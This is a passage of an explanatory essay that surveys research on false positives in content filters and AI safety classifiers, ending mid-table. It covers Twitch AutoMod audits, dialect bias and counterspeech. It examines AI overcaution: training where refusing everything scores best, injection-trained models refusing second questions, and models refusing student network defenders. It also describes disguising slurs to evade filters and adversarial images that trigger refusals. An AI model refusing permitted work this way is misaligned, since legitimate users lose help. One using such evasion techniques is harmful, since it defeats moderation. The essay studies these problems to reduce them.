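If adversaries exploit their knowledge of the rule, a company might try to hide it. *Ambiguous Strategic Classification* (Hikri and Rosenfeld, 2026) models a company that announces several possible rules and privately picks one. People in the model are cautious and adapt only if they can satisfy every rule on the list. Adding a rule to any list can only raise the social burden, because honest people then have one more condition to meet.

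But secrecy also discourages gaming, so the company may not need such a strict rule. When Hikri and Rosenfeld let the company choose the real rule and the decoys together, some ambiguity both improved accuracy and reduced the burden. In one simulation, using a dataset they designed to show what ambiguity could do, accuracy rose from 88.4% with a fully public rule to 99.2% with three possible rules. In another, the burden first fell as they allowed more possible rules, then rose moderately.

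These results probably overstate how well secrecy protects chatbots. An adversary who can send hundreds of test requests can find out which rule the company is using and satisfy only that one, while a newcomer who tries once or twice remains unsure what the rule is.

Who loses most from uncertainty also depends on how people handle it. *The Disparate Effects of Partial Information in Bayesian Strategic Learning* (Avasarala, Wang and Ziani, 2025) models two groups that see a blurred version of a scoring rule, one of which can adapt more easily than the other. When people take the blurred rule at face value, the group that adapts more easily can come out worse, because it puts a lot of effort into changes that do little for its score. When people allow for the blur, the gap between the groups is often smallest at an intermediate level of transparency. Both groups see the same blurred rule in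 this model, but practised adversaries usually know more about a filter than newcomers do.

### Why a more accurate classifier can help both sides

The trade-off between accuracy and burden applies only if the filter's information stays the same. A company with a better classifier may be able to both stop more adversaries and spare more honest users.

Suppose the filter in the newcomer example starts reading whole conversations instead of single messages. Honest requests now start at 0.8 and adversaries' requests at 0.1. With the bar at 0.7, the newcomer gets through at once. The practised adversary has to climb 0.6 instead of 0.4, but at one minute per 0.1 that takes only six minutes, so the better classifier barely slows them down. To stop the adversary as well, the company would need to make each 0.1 take more than 2.5 minutes, which means relying on evidence that is harder to fake.

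An accurate signal can therefore become useless once people adapt to it. Milli and colleagues give the example of likes on a social media page, which may predict quality but are easy to inflate. The stated purpose of a chatbot request has the same weakness, since anyone can type that they are a nurse. Proof of profession is harder to fake, but requiring it would create a new obstacle for honest people who lack the right documents.

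*Collective dynamics of strategic classification* (2025) simulated an ideal classifier that always detected faking. The burden on honest users rose at first but eventually became low, and accuracy became high, partly because the simulated bad users started to improve instead of faking. A borrower can improve by becoming more reliable, but it is less clear what would make a determined attacker ask for something harmless.

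A filter can also decline to decide, rather than allow or block a request. *When In Doubt, Abstain* (2025) studied classifiers with this option and found that it can deter gaming by making it harder. For a chatbot, that could mean asking a follow-up question before answering. This would help honest newcomers if the question were easy for them to answer and hard for an adversary to bluff through. Otherwise, it would be another obstacle for them.

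### The game in which refusing everything is optimal

All of these models at least count turning away someone who deserves to get through as an error, but some training methods for language models don't. In self-play training, one model attacks and another defends, and both learn from the results. *Reflections and Fragments* (La Malfa, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) analyses a version that scores only malicious conversations. The defender gets −1 if the conversation ends in harm and 0 otherwise.

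They assume that refusing every request never causes harm. A defender that always refuses therefore gets the best possible score, 0, against every attacker. Always refusing is also part of a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither side can do better by changing its strategy alone. A defender that answers harmless questions might score 0 too, but the game doesn't reward it for those answers. Similarly, if Milli and colleagues' model stopped counting blocked honest users as errors, the best bar would be one that nobody could reach.

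The solution is to include harmless requests in the training game between attacker and defender. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) gives the defender harmless requests that the attacker has reworded to look dangerous, and penalises the defender for refusing them. The attacker can therefore win by causing either a harmful answer or a wrongful refusal. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) also has an attacker rewrite both harmful and harmless requests, and the defender should answer the harmless ones directly and helpfully.

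La Malfa and colleagues' own experiments show why it is worth measuring both errors. On WildJailbreak, a public set of test requests, training reduced the success rate of attacks on Google's Gemma 4 model from 42% to 36%, but refusals of harmless requests rose from 0.1% to 10.6%. Qwen3.6 did better on a test set drawn from the same source as its training data, where successful attacks fell from 17% to 8% and refusals of harmless requests rose from zero to only 0.3%. Measuring only the attacks would have shown an improvement in both cases and missed the rise in Gemma 4's refusals.

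## Whose posts do social media filters remove by mistake?

Social media filters make many of their mistakes on posts about race, religion, sexuality and disability, because harmless posts on these subjects share words with abuse. The people who write these posts often belong to the groups the filters should protect. Meanwhile, much of the abuse aimed at those groups gets through because it avoids the words that trigger a filter.

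An audit of the live-streaming site Twitch measured both errors on a filter that real streamers use.

### Both kinds of error on Twitch

Twitch streamers can switch on AutoMod, a machine-learning filter that holds back viewers' suspicious live-chat messages for a moderator to review. In *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025) tested AutoMod on channels that only their team could see. One program posted messages, another read the chat as an ordinary viewer would, and a third recorded what AutoMod held back and why.

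The team sent over 107,000 comments from four public datasets, with AutoMod's filters for discrimination and slurs at their strictest setting.

| Dataset | Contents | Hateful messages flagged | Harmless messages flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| SBIC | Real social media posts | 19% | 9% |
| DynaHate | Messages people wrote to fool hate-speech classifiers | 41% | 41% |
| ToxiGen | Machine-written statements about minority groups | 7% | 2% |
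| Implicit Hate Corpus | Real posts, with the hatred expressed indirectly | 6% | 3% |
| All four | | 22% | 16% |

AutoMod missed 78% of the hateful messages overall and 94% of those in the Implicit Hate Corpus. On DynaHate, it flagged hateful and harmless messages equally often, so a flagged message was no more likely to be hateful than an unflagged one. DynaHate is deliberately hard, though, and most chat on a real stream would cause fewer false positives than these datasets did.

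Both errors seem to come from AutoMod's reliance on particular words. About 90% of the hateful messages it missed contained no swear words, while 73% of the harmless DynaHate messages it flagged contained them. The team then replaced the name of each group with a slur for that group in 110 offensive posts that AutoMod had missed, and AutoMod flagged all of them.

Twitch's rules allow some sensitive words when the speaker clearly means them in an empowering or affectionate way. To test whether AutoMod followed this rule, the team chose 20 sensitive phrases and had OpenAI's GPT-4o write harmless sentences around them, some educational and some supportive. One sentence said that all LGBTQ people should live freely. AutoMod flagged 89.5% of these sentences at its middle setting and 98.5% at its strictest. Supportive context therefore helped little in this test, though the team deliberately chose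 difficult phrases, so these rates don't apply to harmless chat in general.

Shukla and colleagues also tested the filter on indirect hate, using the Implicit Hate Corpus, and found that moving from the middle setting to the strictest raised the share of hateful messages caught only from 6.3% to 6.4%. A streamer who turned the filter up to stop such messages would block almost no more of them and lose most of the supportive sentences that used to get through. The result could be different for cruder abuse, which the team did not test at each setting.

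AutoMod also appears to assess each message separately. It blocked 35 of the 100 hateful messages the team sent, and it blocked the same 35 when the team mixed in 100 harmless ones.

Better detection was possible at the time. The team gave seven openly available language models Twitch's guidelines and tested them on a sample of the messages. The models caught between 72% and 86% of the hateful ones, compared with 24% for AutoMod, and scored higher on a combined measure that penalises false positives. But live chat needs almost immediate decisions, and running a language model on every message could be slow or expensive.

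### What relying on words does to each side

Harassers can usually insult someone without using the words that trigger a filter, and they can also disguise those words. When the team tested what a user who understood the filter could do, one kind of disguise cut the share of messages flagged from 100% to 4%. AutoMod did better on a few very common slurs, catching almost every disguised version.

Twitch repeatedly banned the team's accounts, probably because they looked fraudulent, but the team created 30 accounts to finish the work.

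Some honest users can't easily avoid the words that filters flag. A teacher may need to use an offensive word to explain why it is offensive, and a gay viewer has to name their sexuality to say that they are gay. Harassers can change their wording more easily than people whose subject is the word itself, so a stricter filter can hurt honest users more, as in the models of strategic classification.

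A word-based filter still stops careless people who type slurs openly, and most viewers never use the words that trigger it. A moderator can release a message that AutoMod has wrongly held back, although in a fast chat the conversation may be over by then. Streamers can set AutoMod to allow particular words, but this lets harassers use them too.

### How other companies' filters compare

Many websites rent their filters from large technology companies. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) sent more than five million queries to five of these filtering services between March and August 2024. The table shows their results on Civil Comments, a set of fairly long online comments, and on SBIC, where more of the hatred is indirect. Half of the test items in each set were hateful.

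| Service | Civil Comments: harmless flagged | Civil Comments: hateful missed | SBIC: harmless flagged | SBIC: hateful missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 8% | 8% | 13% | 25% |
| Google Natural Language | 58% | 2% | 50% | 22% |
| Microsoft Azure Content Moderator | 20% | 28% | 32% | 42% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 17% | 26% | 9% | 53% |
| Perspective API | 3% | 21% | 22% | 55% |

Amazon's results on Civil Comments show that a commercial filter could keep both misses and false positives fairly low, at least on comments clear enough that all the human annotators had agreed about them, which were the only ones the team used. Google's service caught nearly all the hateful comments in that set but also flagged more than half of the harmless ones. All five services did badly on HateXplain, a set of short posts, where they flagged between 41% and 77% of the harmless items.

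Some of these errors came from the choice of threshold, the score above which a filter flags a statement. On ToxiGen, Perspective API, a free service from Google's sister company Jigsaw, flagged only 1% of harmless statements but missed 75% of hateful ones. Yet it would score a randomly chosen hateful statement above a randomly chosen harmless one about 83% of the time. A lower threshold would therefore have caught many more hateful statements, but also flagged more harmless ones. The website that uses the service usually has to choose the threshold, and Hartmann and colleagues want the companies that provide these services to give better guidance on it.

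The services also made more mistakes about some groups than others. Google's service flagged 385 of 400 ToxiGen statements about Jewish people. Half of the statements were harmless, so it must have flagged at least 185 harmless ones. Across the services, the team found too many flags on content about Black, Jewish, Muslim and LGBTQ people, and on posts that argued against hate speech. The services also missed a lot of indirect hatred, especially against LGBTQ people.

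These audits show which subjects trigger a filter, but not whose posts it removes, since anyone could write a harmless statement about Muslims. The tests are also about two years old, and the companies may have improved their filters since.

### Who says they lose posts

Platforms mostly publish error figures as totals for all users, so researchers have turned to surveys. In *Disproportionate Removals and Differing Content Moderation Experiences* (2021), Haimson, Delmonaco and colleagues asked 909 people in the United States whether a social media site had taken down their content or account in the past year for reasons they disagreed with. Overall, 29% had lost content and 12% had lost an account.

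Transgender, conservative and Black participants stood out for losing content or accounts. Among transgender participants, 46% had lost content, compared with 26% of cisgender participants. Among conservatives, 34% had, compared with 25% of political moderates. Transgender people and conservatives were also about twice as likely as their comparison groups to have lost an account. More Black participants (16%) than white participants (10%) had lost an account, but the difference in content removals between them could have been due to chance.

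These figures count disputed removals, some of which may have been correct. The team therefore ran a second survey, asking 207 people from the three groups to describe what the sites had removed, and compared their answers with the sites' rules.

When platforms removed conservatives' posts, they usually seemed to be following their rules. A fifth of the conservative participants had lost content that the researchers judged clearly false, mostly about Covid-19, compared with 3% of the transgender and Black participants. One conservative was banned for 30 days for writing that he hated LGBT people, and he thought the post was simply true.

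Removals from transgender and Black participants more often looked wrongful or fell into a grey area. About 21% of transgender participants lost content that a site classed as adult but that seemed to follow the rules, compared with 3% of conservatives. One lost videos of cats playing and napping, which the site labelled as sexual. Among Black participants, 11% lost posts about racism or racial justice, compared with 1% of conservatives.

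Some participants had lost posts that fell into a grey area. These posts made hostile generalisations about men or white people, which a site's rules might forbid whoever writes them. Haimson and colleagues argue that such posts mean something different when they come from a marginalised group. That may be a good reason to change the rule, but removing a post that breaks the existing rule isn't a false positive.

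The survey is weak evidence about filters specifically. Participants often couldn't know whether software or a person had removed their post, and about 23% of the content removals came from other users acting as moderators. The researchers saw only descriptions of the posts. They also say they are all politically liberal, which could have affected how they judged borderline cases. But the survey shows why equal removal rates wouldn't prove that a filter was fair. Two groups could lose the same share of their posts even if most of one group's removals were correct and most of the other's were mistaken.

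Companies could measure this themselves. Haimson and colleagues cite a report that Facebook's researchers did so in 2019 for a proposed system to disable Instagram accounts automatically. They reportedly found that the system was 50% more likely to disable Black users' accounts than white users'. Their superiors then stopped the research, according to the report, and the company later introduced similar rules without testing them for racial bias.

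### Dialect and reclaimed slurs

Sabadin and colleagues review two studies from 2019 that found evidence that classifiers penalise African American English. In one, Sap and colleagues found that models trained on common hate-speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label a tweet as offensive if it was in African American English. Part of the problem came from the people who labelled the training data. Annotators were less likely to call a tweet offensive when the researchers told them which dialect it was probably in. In the other study, Davidson and colleagues trained classifiers on five datasets and found racial bias in all of them.

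A related problem is reclaimed slurs, which are insults that members of the target group now use for themselves, often with pride or affection. In a 2021 test called HateCheck, two research models and two commercial services correctly classified only about 18% to 40% of reclaimed slurs as harmless. They classified harmless swearing almost perfectly, perhaps because their training data contained many more examples of it.

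Language models can take more context into account than older classifiers, but early language models didn't use it well. In *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias*, Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues (2024) turned tweets by non-binary people into 109 templates and inserted different LGBTQ slurs. Six transgender or non-binary annotators judged 15.5% of the resulting posts harmful if the author belonged to the group that the slur describes, and 82.4% of the same posts harmful if the author did not.

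The correct decision therefore depended heavily on whether the author was a member, which the text often doesn't reveal. When GPT-3.5 judged the posts without information about the author, its precision was only 18%, measured against the annotators' ratings for posts by members. Flagging every post would have done almost as well. Telling the models that the author was a member helped little on its own. Adding worked examples with explanations helped more, raising the precision of Meta's LLaMA 2 from 19% to 40%. All the models did worst on posts that clearly implied the author was a member, for instance by saying "us".

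These models are now old, but newer filters still have this problem. Sabadin and colleagues tested 55 combinations of system and language, and in 51 of them the system was worse than a native speaker at separating hateful sentences from harmless ones that resembled them. More capable systems did better in nine of the eleven languages but remained close to guessing in Arabic and in Hindi written in Latin script, so the gap between the best-served and worst-served languages widened.

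Members of a community don't always agree on the right answer either. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) asked 21 Black, LGBTQ and women annotators about 300 posts that contained slurs for their own communities. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored between 0.17 and 0.20 on whether a filter should report a post by a member of the community. Agreement did not exceed 0.33 on any question.

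Dorn and colleagues found much higher agreement, perhaps partly because they had picked tweets in which non-binary people seemed to use slurs without contempt, while Chance and colleagues took posts by unknown authors from X and from hate-speech datasets. The 2026 study is small and recruited people through networks for AI researchers, so it can't show what these communities think as a whole. But it suggests that some posts have no agreed label, in which case a filter's measured false positive rate depends on whom the testers ask.

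Chance and colleagues also compared the annotators' answers with Perspective API's scores. For posts containing the n-word, the scores were close to what annotators wanted if the author was not Black, but much too high if the author was Black. The scores for the f-word matched the annotators' answers about equally badly whether or not the author belonged to the group the word targets. Those for the b-word matched slightly better if the author was a woman.

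A platform could try to avoid these mistakes by considering who wrote a post, but it would have to collect or guess people's race and sexuality. If it relied on what people wrote in their profiles, harassers could claim to belong to the groups they harass.

### When ordinary users disguise their words

Honest users sometimes use the same methods as adversaries. Haimson and colleagues cite press reports that Black activists on Facebook used slang, emojis and hashtags to discuss racism without having their posts removed. Some also kept back-up accounts and told one another when Facebook suspended someone and which posts had caused it.

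These methods take effort that other users don't have to make, and the social burden measures this kind of effort. People also have to learn the code before they can use it, so it helps an established activist more than someone posting about racism for the first time. Readers who don't know the code may not understand the post, which matters if it is meant to persuade people outside the group.

The code may also stop working. One Black participant in the survey said that Facebook removed critical posts about white people even when they used the abbreviation "yt people". If a platform trains its filter to recognise disguised spellings because harassers use them, the filter will probably also catch some of these posts. Their writers would then need a new code and, unlike a harasser, may be risking an account that holds years of contacts and photographs.

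Other users say less. Chance and colleagues describe Black users who censor themselves to avoid losing visibility. The posts they hold back never appear in a platform's error figures, because there is nothing to remove or appeal. It is unclear how common either response is, because the evidence is mainly individual testimony.

### Did automated flags make Wikipedia fairer to newcomers?

Human moderators have biases too, so an imperfect classifier can sometimes make their decisions fairer. On Wikipedia, volunteers looking for vandalism often pay special attention to people without an account or a profile page, who include honest newcomers as well as vandals. The volunteers may overlook similar damage by established editors.

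TeBlunthuis, Hill and Halfaker (2020), in *Effects of Algorithmic Flagging on Fairness*, studied a tool that puts coloured flags beside suspicious Wikipedia edits. A model scores each edit by how likely it is to be damaging, and the tool shows a flag if the score passes a threshold. A volunteer then decides whether to undo the edit. The study compared edits just above and just below each threshold on 23 language editions. These edits had almost the same score, so a sudden jump at the threshold in how often volunteers undid them was probably an effect of the flag.

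Volunteers undid flagged edits more often, and the increase was largest for established editors. The flags therefore made treatment more equal mainly by exposing more of the established editors' mistakes, without sparing newcomers.

The team also looked for unfair decisions by counting how often a third person reversed a volunteer's decision to undo an edit. This happened less often when the edit had a flag, which suggests that the flags led to better decisions, but people who saw the flag may instead have been more reluctant to object. TeBlunthuis and colleagues conclude that flags can increase fairness in some settings, but the effect depends on which signs of inexperience moderators can see.

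The result might not carry over to a filter that removes posts by itself. The Wikipedia model was biased against people without accounts, who made 94% of the edits close to its "very likely damaging" threshold. Volunteers kept about 15% of the edits in that range. An automatic filter with the same threshold would have removed some of those edits, and most of the people affected would probably have been editors without accounts.

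## What happens to users who are provoked or deliberately set up?

Someone who answers an insult with another insult may break a platform's rules as clearly as the person who started it. Removing the reply is then a correct detection, though it can be unfair if the first insult stays up. Someone who shares a screenshot of the insult, or describes it without abusing anyone, usually hasn't broken a rule, so removing that post is usually a false positive.

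*NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) quotes a TikTok rule that banned "retaliatory harassment" but allowed counterspeech that didn't harass anyone. Counterspeech means replies that challenge hateful or false messages.

The two people need different remedies. A more accurate classifier could spare the person who shared the screenshot, but it would still flag the person who retaliated. Only a different rule, a lighter penalty or a filter that also caught the instigator would help the person who retaliated.

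### Ordinary people post more abuse after seeing it

In *Anyone Can Become a Troll*, Cheng, Bernstein and colleagues (2017) had 667 paid participants take a short quiz and then comment on a news article about the US presidential primaries. Some got a quiz so hard that they averaged about two correct answers out of 15, and they learned that they had done worse than average, which put them in a bad mood. Separately, some participants saw three trolling comments already posted under the article, while others saw three harmless ones.

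When the quiz was easy and the earlier comments were harmless, 35% of the participants' posts counted as trolling. A bad mood or trolling in the earlier comments alone raised the share to just under half, and both together raised it to 68%.

These are shares of posts, not of people, and "trolling" included sarcasm and off-topic remarks, many of which a filter for abuse should ignore. Participants also could not leave without posting at least one comment. On the other hand, the trolling comments attacked Hillary Clinton rather than the participants, and a personal attack might have had a larger effect.

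Cheng and colleagues found a similar pattern in 16.5 million comments on CNN.com from 2012 and 2013, where readers could flag abusive posts. People with no flags in earlier discussions wrote 26% of the flagged posts. Some of them may have been persistent trolls who had not yet been flagged, but the surrounding conversation also mattered. If readers had flagged none of the first four posts in a thread, a newcomer to the thread had a 2% chance of writing a flagged fifth post. The chance was 7% if they had flagged one of the four and 49% if they had flagged all four.

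Part of that increase probably comes from topics that make everyone angry. The difference was smaller when the team compared threads under the same article. Readers flagged 9.6% of later posts in threads that opened with a flagged post, and 5.9% in other threads.

### What a filter misses when it reads one message

Cheng and colleagues also tried to predict who would write a flagged post, without using the post's text. Recent posts in the thread predicted this better than the user's whole history of flagged posts. For users with clean records, predictions that ignored the conversation were barely better than guessing.

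A filter can often recognise an insult from the text alone. But the same insult could come from a habitual harasser or from someone having a bad day, and a filter that sees only one message can't tell which. This matters much more when the penalty is losing the account than when it is losing the message. *Investigating toxicity changes of cross-community redditors from 2 billion posts and comments* recommends that moderators consider how a user usually behaves instead of banning them for one tasteless comment. This would protect established users better than newcomers, who have no record of good behaviour.

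Letting the filter read the whole conversation wouldn't necessarily help provoked users. A classifier trained to predict which posts get flagged could learn that posts following abuse tend to be abusive, and give every reply in a hostile thread a higher score for abuse. Someone calmly defending the target would then be closer to being flagged than if they had written the same words in a friendly thread. Similarly, a language model may treat a request as more suspicious because of the user's explanation. If a company wants provocation to count in a user's favour, it has to build that into its rules or penalties.

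It could also slow people down. On CNN.com, people who had just written a flagged post were most likely to write another if they posted again within five minutes, and the risk fell the longer they waited. Twitter tried asking users to reconsider before they sent a message that looked offensive. *A Critical Reflection on the Use of Toxicity Detection Algorithms* (Warner, Strohmayer and colleagues, 2024) cites an evaluation in which users deleted 9% of these messages and revised 22%. A prompt like this gives a provoked person a chance to cool off without blocking anything, but an instigator can also use it to learn, without penalty, which wordings the filter recognises.

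### Should it matter who started it?

Most people seem to think rudeness is more acceptable when it answers rudeness. In *Two Wrongs Is What Makes It More Right*, Osborne, Abdurahman and colleagues used 2.25 million Reddit comments to compare how users rewarded rude replies to civil posts and to rude ones. They then ran five preregistered experiments, committing to a plan in advance, with 848 participants in total.

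*Study finds retaliatory incivility is judged less harshly than instigatory incivility* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2026) reports that Reddit users were about seven times more likely to upvote a rude comment if it answered someone else's rudeness. Hockey and baseball fans also preferred players who retaliated over those who started a fight. In a workplace experiment, participants were more lenient towards a colleague who was rude back to the instigator, but not towards one who took it out on an uninvolved person.

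In the last experiment, 240 participants read an email exchange at an imaginary company and rated the people in it. They judged retaliators less harshly than instigators but still rated them below the midpoint for morality and respect. They liked civil replies best and generally preferred a neutral reply to a rude one.

This supports a lighter penalty for retaliation better than it supports an exemption. The participants were all in the United States, and most judged situations they had only read about or imagined, where it was clear who had started the conflict. In a real argument, each side may sincerely believe the other started it. An exemption would also give harassers an obvious excuse.

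### People who quote or describe abuse

It is hard to object to a hateful claim without repeating some of it. Gligorić and colleagues tested whether classifiers could tell hateful statements from expert-written replies that challenged them. The replies were all harmless but often reused a few words from the statements they answered.

| Classifier | Harmless replies flagged | Hateful statements missed |
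|---|---|---|
| ToxiGen HateBERT | 24% | 78% |
| Perspective API, toxicity score | 20% | 37% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 11% | 22% |
| GPT-4 | 9% | 20% |

In a similar test on false claims about Covid-19 vaccines, GPT-4 wrongly flagged 10% of the corrections, and an older classifier built to detect fake news flagged 98%. Many of these errors seem to come from mistaking a quotation for the writer's own view. Across both tests, GPT-4 flagged 16% of the replies in which it made that mistake, and 5% of the others. Instructions that explained the difference between quoting a claim and asserting it significantly reduced the models' errors.

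These models are now several generations old, and the hate-speech test was so small that GPT-4's 9% could easily have been 4% or 14%. But in Sabadin and colleagues' 2026 tests, newer filters still often flagged harmless sentences, including some that quoted abuse in order to condemn it.

*People who share encounters with racism are silenced online* (Lee, Gligoric and colleagues, 2024) tested five widely used moderation algorithms, including the newest language models at the time, on real posts from a social media platform for neighbours in which people described experiencing racism. The algorithms disproportionately flagged these posts as toxic, and users disproportionately flagged them for removal. (The paper's summary doesn't name the platform, but the description of *Double Jeopardy*, a Russell Sage Foundation grant to two of the researchers for work on the same subject, mentions Nextdoor.)

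In *Won't you be my neighbor?*, the thesis that preceded the paper, Lee (2023) used millions of posts to compare accounts of racism with accounts of other bad experiences unrelated to race. Posts about any bad experience are likely to sound negative, so negative tone alone doesn't explain the difference. An algorithm's flag doesn't necessarily lead to removal, because a platform can choose a higher threshold or ask a person to check.

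In a follow-up experiment, just seeing such a post suppressed gave Black Americans a more negative view of the community and their place in it. A count of wrongly removed posts doesn't include this effect on others who notice.

Lee and colleagues also found that reframing the platform's guidelines for users made people of all political leanings less likely to silence accounts of racism. This remedy addresses human flagging, so an automated filter would need something else, perhaps instructions like the ones Gligorić and colleagues gave their models.

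When a racist incident happens on the street, an online filter can't catch the person responsible, and the only post it can remove is the victim's account of what happened.

### Three people who lost posts on Facebook

In 2016, the Black Lives Matter activist Shaun King posted a screenshot of a racist email he had received. As Addady (2016) reported in *Facebook Apologizes for Blocking a Black Lives Matter Activist*, Facebook removed the post and banned King from posting for 24 hours. Its rules allowed people to share someone else's hate speech to raise awareness, and the company later apologised for the mistake. King got his account back after about six hours by asking people he knew at Facebook, which most users can't do.

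*Proving Their Point*, by the digital-rights group EFF, describes a similar case from 2017, when Facebook suspended the writer Ijeoma Oluo for posting screenshots of threats and racist comments she had received there.

In EFF's main example, Carolyn Wysinger, a teacher, shared a post about the actor Liam Neeson that had angered her, and added that "white men are so fragile". Facebook deleted it within fifteen minutes, by Wysinger's account, and threatened a 72-hour ban if she posted it again. King and Oluo were quoting other people's abuse, whereas Wysinger made her own generalisation about a racial group. A rule against such generalisations could cover her post, so Facebook may have correctly detected a violation, even though she had been provoked.

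These cases don't show how often this happens. They became known because the people involved were prominent or spoke to journalists, and the accounts don't indicate whether software or a human moderator made the decision. They establish that a platform can punish someone for sharing the abuse they received, even when its own rules allow them to share it.

### Adversaries who cause false positives on purpose

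An adversary can sometimes silence someone without provoking them. *Who Gets Flagged*, an experiment on bias in reporting, points out that posts can come down because other users report them as well as because a classifier flags them. Groups can abuse this by reporting the same harmless account together. *Experiences of Censorship on TikTok Across Marginalised Identities* (2024) cites 2023 research by Carolina Are, who found that LGBTQ+ people and sex workers can face targeted reporting campaigns as a form of harassment.

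Wrongly removing a post or restricting an account is a filter's false positive if software does it automatically once enough reports arrive, but it is a moderator's mistake if a person reads the reports and makes the decision. The research on these reporting campaigns shows that people experience them, but not how often they succeed or which kind of mistake is more common.

A harasser can bait someone with remarks that stay within the rules, then report the angry reply. The report would be accurate and the removal correct, so a platform that looked only for false reports would miss the baiting.

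Adversaries can also make classifiers reject harmless material. In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026) altered ordinary images in ways that people are not supposed to notice, then tested four safety classifiers that check requests containing both text and pictures. When simulated users added the altered images to harmless requests, the attack got the requests rejected 78% to 84% of the time. The team could also steer a classifier towards flagging a particular violation, such as violence or sexual content.

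Shi and colleagues imagine a rival company or a vandal posting altered pictures of pets or landscapes online, where other people would download them and use them with a chatbot. Users whose requests were rejected would not know why, and rewording the requests would rarely help because the attack works with many different wordings. If the company also restricts accounts after repeated flags, innocent users could face those restrictions too, although the experiments covered only the rejections.

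Shi and colleagues assume that the attacker has full access to the classifier, which is realistic if its files are public but not if a company keeps them private. Theirs is a laboratory result, and they don't report anyone using the method against real users. Tightening a filter, usually a defense against attackers, would probably make this attack easier, because with a lower threshold a harmless picture's score would not have to rise as far to be blocked. And if false positives frustrate users into switching safety filters off, as Shi and colleagues fear, more harmful requests would get through.

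### Do instigators get away with it?

A filter could plausibly punish provoked users more often than instigators, even if it produces no false positives. Practised harassers can avoid explicit words, which is how most of the hateful messages got past Twitch's filter. Someone who has just lost their temper is less likely to choose words carefully.

Suppose a filter catches 90% of explicit abuse and 20% of indirect abuse. In 1,000 hypothetical exchanges, both people break the rules, but 70% of the instigators do it indirectly and 70% of the people they provoke do it explicitly. The filter catches 41% of the instigators and 69% of the retaliators. If the two outcomes are independent, it catches only the retaliator in about 407 exchanges and only the instigator in about 127. There are no false positives, because everyone the filter catches broke the rules. The unfairness comes from the false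 negatives, which are more common among instigators.

There is good evidence that hostile surroundings make ordinary people post more abuse, and that some filters miss indirect hatred and flag explicit words. The evidence is much weaker that instigators tend to be indirect and the people they provoke explicit, and none of these studies measured that.

The CNN.com data can't show whether flagged users were provoked by posts that went unflagged. Cheng and colleagues identified hostile threads by their flagged posts, so they could see only the instigators whom readers had caught. If a subtle provocation went unflagged but the reply was flagged, the reply would appear in the data as unprovoked.

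Gligorić and colleagues come closer, because they tested models on both hateful statements and replies to them. If the errors were independent, ToxiGen HateBERT would pass the attack and flag the reply in about 19% of pairs, and GPT-4 in about 2%. The real figures could well be lower, because a reply that repeats an attack's wording will tend to get a similar score. Experts wrote these replies to be harmless, so the results don't show how the models treat people who retaliate.

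The missing study would follow both sides of the same exchange. Researchers would sample real arguments, including posts that a platform had removed, and have people read each full conversation to judge who started it and which messages broke the rules. They would then compare how often the filter caught rule-breaking messages from instigators and from people who retaliated. They would also count how often it blocked messages that broke no rules but quoted, described or calmly answered the abuse.

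Repeating this before and after a platform tightened its filter would show whether the change widened the gap. Only the platforms have the removed posts, so outside researchers would need their cooperation. They would also need a way to handle arguments that began elsewhere, since the first message on the platform may be a reply.

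## Which users do language models wrongly refuse?

Language models wrongly refuse people whose legitimate work looks like an attack, and the best evidence is about people who defend computer networks. These false positives include degraded help as well as outright blocks. Results for other groups that might seem likely to suffer, such as speakers of some dialects or people with little schooling, vary a lot between models and filters. Some apparent refusals turn out to be failures to interpret the request correctly.

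### Learning what attacks look like

A company can make a model more resistant to attacks by training it on attacks alongside harmless text. If most of the attacks share a superficial feature, the model can do well in training just by reacting to that feature. It will then react to the same feature in harmless text.

In *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) looked for shortcuts like this in defences against prompt injection, an attack that plants instructions in what a model reads. They compared two open-weight models, Llama 3 and Mistral, with versions trained to resist injection using two published methods, StruQ and SecAlign.

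In one test, each prompt contained two unrelated, harmless exam questions. The table shows how often the trained models refused each one when the questions came from a broad set of academic subjects. The untrained models refused no more than 4% of these questions.

| Model and training | First question refused | Second question refused |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 with StruQ | 6.0% | 90.0% |
| Llama 3 with SecAlign | 3.5% | 34.0% |
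| Mistral with StruQ | 2.4% | 62.2% |
| Mistral with SecAlign | 1.1% | 89.6% |

In the training data, the attacker's instruction tends to come late in the prompt, so the models seem to have learned to treat any second instruction as suspect. This helps when the second instruction is in a web page the model is reading, but it works badly for users who ask two things at once. The effect was smaller on a set of 30 competition maths problems, where the trained models refused 13% to 40% of the second questions.

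Li and colleagues also tested 113 harmless prompts containing words that are common in attacks. The safety classifiers ProtectAIv2 and LakeraGuard flagged 54% and 59% of these prompts, compared with 14% and 9% of ordinary harmless ones. The paper attributes these increases of 40 to 50 percentage points to the trigger words, but the two sets of prompts also differed in other ways. When the team deleted the trigger words from these prompts, ProtectAIv2's rate fell by 30 points and LakeraGuard's by only 11, so most of LakeraGuard's increase probably had another cause. The models trained with StruQ and SecAlign reacted less to these prompts. Their refusal rates were at most about 12 points higher than those of a model without this training, and one refused none of the prompts.

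The paper's third claim, that the defences make models worse at unfamiliar topics, has the least support. Average accuracy on the exam questions fell, for example from 31.6% to 12.8% for Llama 3 with StruQ. But wrong answers lower accuracy as well as refusals, and nearly all the averages equal those from the two-question test. The models' tendency to treat second questions as suspect could therefore explain most of the loss.

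Shortcuts like these won't affect all users equally. Most people never type "sudo", one of the trigger words the paper mentions, but system administrators use it constantly because it runs a command with administrator rights.

### Students defending a network

In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) analysed 2,390 requests to language models from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. Every request came from someone with permission to defend the system, so the researchers counted every refusal as a mistake.

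The models refused 12.2% of the students' requests. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused the most (19.5%), followed by GPT-4o (10.2%) and Llama 3.3 (6.6%). The rate also depended on what the students asked for and how they phrased it.

| Type of request | Share refused |
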